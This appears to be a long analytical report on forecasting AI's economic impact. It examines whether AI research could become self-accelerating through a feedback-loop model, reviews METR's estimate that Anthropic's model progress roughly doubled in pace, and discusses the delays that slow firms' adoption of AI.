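If firms are slow to use AI, it could cross the capability threshold years before it crosses the deployment and output thresholds. It could also cross the deployment threshold without ever crossing the output threshold. A narrow yes goes with GDP growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline, so someone who agrees with them about GDP could still expect a yes.

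Growth could also pass 10 percent even if the answer to the working question is no. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work in 2030. Even if that work took no human time, it would be well below the half needed for the answer to be yes.

The extreme scenario doesn't quite reach the capability threshold either. If people used AI for every task it could affect, AI would do 45 percent of all work without a worker and make another 5 percent about 2.2 times as fast, which is less than the three times the working question requires. The output threshold can therefore be reached before all the others.

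The thresholds are still related. If the economy grew by 15 percent in 2029 because AI was taking over cognitive work, firms would have seven more years to get from 30 percent of all work to more than half, and a yes would become much more likely.

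## Testing whether AI research could keep speeding itself up

New ideas added almost nothing to growth in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, because the model behind them left out AI's effect on AI research. A weak effect would speed up research only temporarily, but a strong enough one could keep AI progress accelerating even with no growth in human researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the automated researchers' ability to find them. It could also begin before research is fully automated.

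### Research without help from AI

Suppose a lab's algorithmic efficiency is 100 on some index, and its researchers add 100 points in a year. To double efficiency again the next year, the same team would have to add 200 points. The team can build on the first year's discoveries, but it has also used up the easiest improvements. If it adds only 150 points, growth drops from 100 to 75 percent, and it will keep dropping.

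In this example, doubling the existing efficiency multiplied the new improvements by 1.5, an elasticity of about 0.6. Growth speeds up only if the elasticity is above one. In older industries it is well below one, and studies of past AI research also suggest that better algorithms alone don't make research accelerate.

### Adding AI to the loop

Now suppose that better algorithms make AI more capable, and that AI does part of the research. Reaching 200 on the index then also gives the lab more research effort, so the lab adds more than 150 points. If the lab adds more than 200, progress accelerates, even though it has hired nobody and bought no chips.

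Four elasticities describe this loop:

- *a* is the response of new improvements to existing efficiency, with research effort held fixed (0.6 in the example).
- *e* is the response of new improvements to research effort.
- *b* is the response of research effort to AI capability.
- *c* is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

Existing efficiency affects new improvements directly, through *a*, and also by way of capability and effort. Elasticities multiply along a path and add up across paths, so progress accelerates if

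> a + e × b × c > 1

Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* (which is positive, since *a* is below one) gives the condition in the form that Cunningham and colleagues use:

> e / (1 − a) × b × c > 1

The first factor, *e* / (1 − *a*), is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort goes up by one percent and stays there. If *e* is 0.4 in the example, the return is 0.4 / 0.4, or one.

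### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. They take their figure for efficiency, a tripling every year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They define research effort as a combination of staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research, each weighted by its share of spending. They assume that effort has also tripled every year, because staff at leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and this makes the return one.

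To estimate the third factor, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the computing used to train them. Each doubling of that computing is associated with about 4.5 more points, which makes the elasticity 6.5 on the scale they use. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same 4.5 points.

There is almost no direct evidence on the second factor, so they work out how large it would need to be. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency nearly double research effort, which is about enough for the next doubling to come as quickly as the last.

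Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Multiplying the three factors (1 × 0.087 × 6.5) gives 0.56, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

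A loop of that strength still speeds up progress. A lasting 10 percent increase in research effort would eventually make algorithms 10 percent more efficient. That would add 5.6 percent to research effort, which would add another 5.6 percent to efficiency, and so on, for a total efficiency gain of about 23 percent. In the lab example, the team would add about 177 points in the second year instead of 150. Growth would still slow, but only to 88 percent.

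### The weakest inputs

The 9 percent figure is the least reliable part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated their fourfold gain. If they were only twice as productive, each point added about 4 percent. People's speed at their own tasks also differs from total research effort, which includes experiments. And the 16 points describe Opus 4.8, while the fourfold gain comes from a survey that Anthropic published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

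Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent jump. If the first 12 points had doubled research effort and the last four had doubled it again, each of the last four would have raised it by 19 percent, enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think recent points have raised research effort more than earlier ones, so the result describes the period from early 2025 to mid-2026 better than December. Newer evidence, such as METR's measurement from November, could change this factor most.

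The return to research is nearly as uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ widely, partly because some cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, while others cover the whole process. In the table, research effort triples every year and only the growth rate of efficiency varies.

| Growth of efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
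|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Pretraining | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | Whole process | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | Whole process | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would already have been enough. But research effort may have grown faster too, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the labs knows what share of spending this computing represents.

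Combining the lowest return in the table with a twofold gain for engineers gives a loop strength of about 0.2, while the highest return and a fourfold gain give 1.2. The central estimate is below one, but the data are too poor to rule out that the loop strength was already above one.

### Computing for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, so a lab with ten times as many researchers but no more chips might mainly have more people waiting to use them. By one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

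How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace computing, for instance through better-designed experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above one, adding many more AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is below one, the chip supply caps research effort, and an intelligence explosion is implausible.

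The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in total. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the labs used much more of it per researcher. In a first version of the analysis, this implies an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of 2.58, which means that labs can easily replace one with the other.

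The second version assumes that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, so it counts how many nearly full-size experiments a lab could run instead of its raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers because training runs grew so quickly. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is effectively zero and would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab also runs more large experiments.

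The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing at each lab, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments a lab could run constant, though that number is one of the things they needed to measure. The first version is also less secure than it looks. Its elasticity fell from above one to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing another way, though they call this result qualitatively similar.

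Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up depends heavily on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve the method. AI labour could help improve it too. Still, computing power for experiments looks like the most serious limit on this speedup, because a lab can't remove it by making its AI researchers cheaper or more numerous.

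### Improvements that need bigger training runs

The third factor, 6.5, relies on the assumption that better algorithms can substitute for more computing power in training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt this. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested made training about eight times as efficient, far less than the 22,000-fold gain earlier researchers estimated for 2012 to 2023.

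They then compared models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was eight times as efficient as its predecessor at the low end of their experiments and 29 times at a more demanding level of performance. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow.

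If future breakthroughs are like this, a lab with fixed training computing would gain much less from them than the calibration assumes. It might not even notice them, because an idea that helps only in huge models can look useless in a small test.

By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* suggested from statistical fits to published results that improvements of this kind, which change how fast performance rises with scale, had contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled experiments are better evidence on the designs they tested. But their largest models were tiny by current standards, and the experiments only cover innovations up to 2023, before labs began training models to reason at length.

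Another reason for caution, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that labs may have found ideas that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. A lab with a fixed supply of chips would look for ideas that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do, but nobody knows how many such ideas there are.

### Data and judgement

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. The same method works for much of AI research, because an AI agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks.

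Research judgement, such as knowing which question is worth a month of computing, is harder to check. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, whereas spending on human contributors kept producing improvements for longer. If AI finds only the easy improvements, gains in its capability will add less to research effort as those improvements run out.

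Judgement isn't a fixed barrier, though. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, its 2025 models made the better decision half the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

### Growth spurts that stall

The loop can be above one for a while and then fall below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only the second. However efficient the second becomes, overall efficiency can't more than double until somebody improves the first.

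Some improvements also have a limit. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with this kind of code, and less with new model designs. They therefore think growth spurts are likely.

A temporary speedup in AI research can have lasting effects. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) simulates a feedback loop whose strength rises slightly above one, then drops back as research gets harder. Progress slows again, but the capability gained remains, and later milestones arrive years earlier than they would have without AI's help. The simulated dates are illustrative because Burtsev had no data for setting the loop's strength.

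### Narrow and broad acceleration

The discussion so far has treated AI capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also split it into narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so that research could keep speeding itself up while AI got little better at running a hospital ward or settling a dispute with a supplier.

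Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably cover software, mathematics, games and other work that a computer can check, because fast checking lets AI learn without people. Broad capabilities would accelerate too if each gain in algorithmic efficiency kept improving them as much as before, but they would lag if those improvements shrank, for instance because there was too little data on how people do the work.

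A narrow acceleration would have a limited effect on the answer to the working question, because few of the hours the question counts go into software or mathematics. Some of the bookkeeper's work is easy to check, such as whether receipts match the bank statement, but the nurse's hands-on care is not. Progress could still spill over into other work. An automated researcher trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn new work from a few examples, which would help in almost every job.

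Forecasters should therefore be careful about measuring an acceleration with a narrow set of tasks. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would mean only that AI completed tasks of that kind with perfect reliability. It could still lack skills that the tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning on the job.

### The loop through revenue and chips

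A lab doesn't have to hold its computing fixed, because the revenue from better AI can pay for more chips and data. Davidson and colleagues' 2026 growth model treats this economic loop and the research loop together. Cunningham and colleagues use its method to derive a wider condition, in which the strengths of three channels must add up to more than one:

- the research loop described above
- revenue that pays for training computing and data
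- revenue that pays for computing to run experiments and AI researchers

If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the other two channels together need to add only 0.44 to reach 1. So progress could accelerate even if neither the research loop nor the economic loop were strong enough alone. More chips would also ease the shortage of computing power for experiments and allow the larger training runs that some algorithms need.

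The economic loop is slower because chip factories, data centres and power stations take years to build, while a lab can put a better model to work almost at once. Local opposition can stop construction too, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies also have to compete for chips and power with everyone who wants to use AI in ordinary work.

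Nobody has yet estimated the strength of the economic channels. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of their spending is still funded by investors who expect further progress. This funding lets the loop continue for now without enough revenue to support it, but the loop could stop abruptly if investors lost confidence. Spending on AI can't keep tripling every year for long unless the economy grows much faster.

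### Where other forecasts differ

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more optimistic estimate of the research loop in 2025, partly because they assumed a later stage, in which AI had already automated all AI research. The number of automated researchers a lab can run, and therefore its research effort, then rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. The second and third factors multiply to one, so only the return to research matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Eth and Davidson's range for that return as 1 to 4, which puts Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 at the bottom of the range.

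Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also start from full automation and use estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They agree that the loop hasn't reached the threshold yet, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

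Tadepalli tracks two kinds of progress separately instead of assuming full automation. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, and it has to need less computing power to run, because otherwise a fixed supply of chips is spread more thinly over those tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must exceed one for AI research to keep speeding itself up.

Tadepalli estimates the return for the share of tasks by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research that still needs people, which gives a return of 3.45. This is probably the weaker half of the calculation, because METR's tasks are not a random sample of AI research and leave out much of the judgement it needs. The return for running costs is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

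When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which would lower the figure, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which would raise it. The result depends mainly on how fast AI gets cheaper to run. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations where costs fell fastest, and in none of the fifth where they fell slowest.

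Burtsev derives a threshold of one much as Cunningham and colleagues do, but applies it to several labs at once. Suppose that whenever one of two labs improves its AI by 10 percent, its own research later yields another 7 percent, and the other lab gains 4 percent by copying. Each lab alone is below the threshold, but the two together are above it, because each 10 percent improvement leads to a further 11 percent between them. Labs learn from one another, so an estimate based on Anthropic alone could be too low for the industry.

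Ord is more sceptical of what a threshold can show, because a measurement above or below one describes the loop only at that moment and may change as AI improves. Ord puts more weight on how long each trip round the loop takes. Labs may cut the time between generations of AI from months to weeks, but training and testing a new model will always take some time. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress in an explosion would first accelerate while the loop gets shorter, then continue steadily at a much faster rate, and finally plateau, though other courses are possible.

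Even that steady growth could greatly change the answer to the working question. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, labs would still make a decade of progress every year.

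## Measuring how much AI is already speeding up AI research

The September calibration relied on a guess about how much AI helps AI researchers, because outsiders had almost no data on it. In November METR published an estimate based on eleven weeks inside Anthropic. It mainly covers the pace of AI progress, meaning how fast AI capabilities improve relative to an earlier period. This differs from research uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful labour of AI researchers. An uplift of ten is equivalent to giving every researcher ten days of working time per calendar day, but the company's models might still improve only twice as fast as before, because experiments have to wait for chips.

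### What METR found at Anthropic

Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, the computing used for training, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They didn't try Anthropic's unreleased models, but they saw their scores and the dates when most employees got access to them. Those dates matter because even a model that is never released can help build its successor.

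Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it allows only for uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other reasonable analyses, such as those that make different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these analyses fit the data about equally well.

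When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and presumably make 1.4 the better estimate. Another possibility is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would favour 1.9.

It also matters whether the scores jumped once or started climbing faster, because only a steeper climb keeps adding to progress. The scores of public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with progress otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out. But a jump combined with a steeper climb also fits well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos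 and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Someone relying only on public benchmarks might reasonably estimate that progress is about 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as before.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate if the pace has doubled, or to about 1.3 times if the true pace is 1.4 times the old rate.

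Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. So far AI mostly helps people do research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

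Readers can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding either.

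There are fairly good reasons to trust METR. It controlled its own conclusions and took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose some of it by criticising redactions. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Rapid progress might attract both investors and regulators, so it is unclear which way the planned sale would bias what Anthropic chose to show.

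METR's overall estimate, which uses the hidden evidence, is close to the 1.9 from its main benchmark analysis. Giving the hidden evidence little weight is therefore a reason to widen the range, mostly downwards, but not to dismiss the acceleration.

Anthropic's own estimates are similar. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may already have passed the company's early warning threshold in July. This only weakly confirms the November estimate,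 since both reports draw on Anthropic's internal data.

### From a doubled pace to research uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates how large that multiple would be.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Suppose each used to triple every year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling that pace means growing ninefold twice in a year, or 81-fold. Training compute still only triples, so algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold. That is three triplings a year instead of one, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. The factor would be smaller if algorithms had contributed more than half of the earlier growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three, which also allows for doubt about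 the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

METR's graph is roughly consistent with this example. Its recent trend is about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading. On Epoch's index, 4.5 points correspond to a doubling of effective compute. If AECI points are worth the same, effective compute is growing about 85-fold a year.

The second step accounts for the computing that experiments need. Cotra assumes that labour and this computing matter equally, so quadrupling labour only doubles the rate of discovery. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. The table repeats both steps for other estimates of the pace, assuming that algorithms and training computing contribute equally at the start.

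| Pace of AI progress due to AI | Speed of algorithmic progress | Research uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

The equal weighting in the second step is a convenient guess. The uplift needed to double the pace would fall from 9 to 7.4 if labour had a weight of 55 percent, and rise to 27 if its weight were a third. The calculation also assumes that labour can replace computing fairly easily. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the speed of algorithmic progress, which isn't enough to double the overall pace.

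Davidson draws the reverse conclusion, that a doubling achieved with more labour rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments, is hard to reconcile with METR's findings. Computing could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always thought more plausible. His conclusion also holds only if AI labour caused the acceleration, and the evidence for that is redacted.

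In the third step, Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates today's uplift at ten, but this step is very uncertain. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples in a year but has grown at twice that rate for six months, leaving it 1.7 times as high as it would have been. With a return to research of one, keeping up the pace takes 1.7 times the research effort, and therefore three times the labour, because labour is half of the effort. Multiplying by the original four gives 12. If algorithms had instead improved three times as fast for those six months, the same calculation would give 81.

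No one reports an uplift anywhere near 81. So ideas may be getting harder to find more slowly than this calculation assumes, or algorithmic progress may have sped up by less than a factor of three. Davidson also thinks reinforcement learning, in which models learn from graded attempts, made AI easier to improve for a while. If so, less of the speed-up came from AI labour. Faster hiring would also mean AI labour contributed less, because Cotra assumes the human workforce kept growing at roughly its old rate.

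Cotra notes that ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Technical workers in METR's wider survey reported gains in the value of their work only half to two-thirds as large as their gains in speed. At the same proportion, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean a six- to eightfold gain in value. An uplift of three to ten times seems defensible for Anthropic in October.

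### What eight times as much code implies

Records of finished code don't depend on how fast people feel they are working. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) works out what that implies about how much AI is speeding up research.

Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, the uplift is the growth in code raised to the power of coding's share of time:

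> research uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift comes out between about 2.7 and 3.1 however well code can replace other research work. If code replaces that work poorly, researchers soon have all the code they need, so they spend less time coding and more time on other work. Producing eight times as much code in fewer hours means that each hour of coding has become more than 20 times as productive. If code replaces other work easily, researchers code nearly all day, and each hour of coding need only be about four times as productive to yield eight times the code.

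But a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. If AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a comparable task, though the sample was tiny. Correcting for both brings the uplift down to about two. Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that maps a project's unfinished tasks.

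Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 from coding alone, though others at METR disagree. The true figure could be higher, because AI probably helps with other work too. If it made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

In the table above, an uplift of about 2.5 goes with a pace of only 1.3. Kwa is more optimistic and calculates that an uplift of 2.8 could raise the pace of research and development to almost 1.8. Much of the difference comes from Cotra's first step, which counts training computing as a separate source of progress that AI labour doesn't speed up. Kwa's estimate is also for the spring, and Anthropic's staff were using stronger models by October. Code per contributor had already risen from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times.

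### Staff surveys and delegated tasks

Surveys inside AI companies have a poor record. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse, and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The report also cited internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its non-public evidence.

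In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out what this means literally, which is that the company would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical employees could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely at the time. Kwa's estimate supports that doubt, at least for the benefit from coding.

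Anthropic has also published a chart of how much of its work Claude does at different levels of autonomy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against inferring faster progress from it. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck in the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. Researchers who use similar models may also converge on similar ideas, so that each becomes more productive without the field advancing any faster.

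This is a good objection to measuring progress by the share of tasks people hand over to AI, but a weaker one to METR's main estimate, which concerns how much better the finished models became.

### Research judgement and other companies

AI's research judgement still lags behind its coding. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Judgement is harder to train than coding because a computer can't easily check it. In April, Anthropic said that AI had sped up engineering more than research judgement. AI could therefore make each experiment much less work without making researchers much better at choosing which to run.

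The public evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly covers single tasks, such as the research tasks that OpenAI's agents can finish without help. According to METR's June update, its Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on information about how the companies used them. The report covered capabilities, alignment and monitoring, but not the pace of progress.

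A doubled pace at Anthropic therefore doesn't imply a doubled pace across the industry. The 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers may be a better guide, though only Anthropic contributed scores for unreleased models.

### Naam's sceptical case

In September, before METR's report, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI was helping to improve itself but that a runaway explosion was not close. Naam estimated that the research loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. Naam also argued that progress showed no runaway acceleration and that real research is harder than benchmarks. As ideas get harder to find, Naam added, keeping up the same pace would take exponentially more resources and perhaps better AI as well.

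METR's report is the most direct response to the point about acceleration, at least for one company and for well-specified tasks. Naam didn't see the acceleration partly because the clearest evidence came from models nobody outside Anthropic knew about. But the response is incomplete, because a doubling of the pace doesn't yet show that the pace keeps rising.

The report doesn't settle whether real research is harder than benchmarks, because most of its public evidence is benchmark scores. The November results on judgement support Naam's view. The report also doesn't refute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Cotra's third step depends on the same effect, but she still expects rapid acceleration because AI labour could grow faster than research gets harder.

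### Whether the loop is now strong enough

A doubled pace is about what a loop too weak to sustain itself would produce. Suppose the loop has a constant strength *x*, below one, while computing and the human workforce keep growing at their usual rates. In the simple model behind the threshold, AI's help eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

> 1 / (1 − x)

A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace. The 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' inputs would multiply it by about 2.3, which fits METR's estimate well. Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the pace by only 11 to 25 percent, which looks too low if METR is right about both the acceleration and AI's share of it.

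But the formula gives the pace after the loop has had time to take effect, and AI has been speeding up research substantially for a year at most. If the pace is still rising, the loop's strength could be above 0.5, and might already be above one.

Another check is how much uplift rises with each index point. At about 29 points a year, AECI would have risen by roughly 17 points between March and October, while the uplift staff reported went from four times to 12 times, a rise of about 7 percent per point. Using Kwa's figure of 2.5 times for the spring and Cotra's of ten times for October gives about 12 percent per point over five months. Cunningham and colleagues needed 15 percent. With their other inputs unchanged, the loop's strength would be about 0.4 using the staff reports and 0.75 using Kwa's and Cotra's figures.

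These figures assume that research effort depends only on how fast researchers work. If computing for experiments makes up half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, the figures fall to about 0.2 and 0.4. A higher return to research would raise them, and Davidson thinks recent progress is mild evidence that the return is higher. With a return of 1.4 instead of 1, the 0.75 figure would just pass the threshold.

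The loop probably remained below the threshold in October, though by a smaller margin than the September calibration suggested. Davidson similarly thinks that AI looks closer to automating research than it had seemed, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". The best test will be whether METR or someone with similar access finds a pace well above two in 2027 while computing is still growing at its usual rate.

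For the working question, a lasting increase in the pace of progress may matter as much as an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should centre on explosions. If progress stayed at double its earlier pace, the ten years to the end of 2036 would bring as much progress as 20 years at the earlier pace. However, METR has shown the faster pace only for well-specified tasks.

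## Estimating how long adoption would take

Faster AI research would let AI reach the capability threshold sooner. The deployment threshold could still come years later, because somebody has to buy the AI, change the work to suit it and take responsibility for its mistakes.

If a hospital wants AI to handle most of its medical secretaries' letters, bookings and records, its IT department has to connect the system to patient files. Lawyers and insurers have to agree on who pays if the AI books the wrong procedure. Managers have to rewrite routines built around secretaries, and staff have to learn what they can safely leave to the system. Some patients will insist on speaking to a person, however good the system is.

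Delays like these already show up in the data. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) compares how many people in each occupation use AI with predictions based on what AI could help them do. The prediction for medical secretaries and administrative assistants was 61 percent, but only 16.8 percent use it. Strict rules about sensitive records are a likely reason. Learning takes time too. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users, though this may be because keener people started earlier.

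### Electric motors, computers and the internet

Factory owners rushed to electrify in the late nineteenth century but saw no notable productivity gains for more than three decades, according to the World Economic Forum's *The latest technology isn't enough* (2019). The gains came just before 1920, after the change in factory layout that Aghion and Bunel describe.

Computers took less time. IBM's personal computer went on sale in 1981, and American productivity growth picked up around 1995. The internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995. Most office work now depends on it, but the change took a few decades and had only small effects on productivity, according to Narayanan's slides for a talk titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

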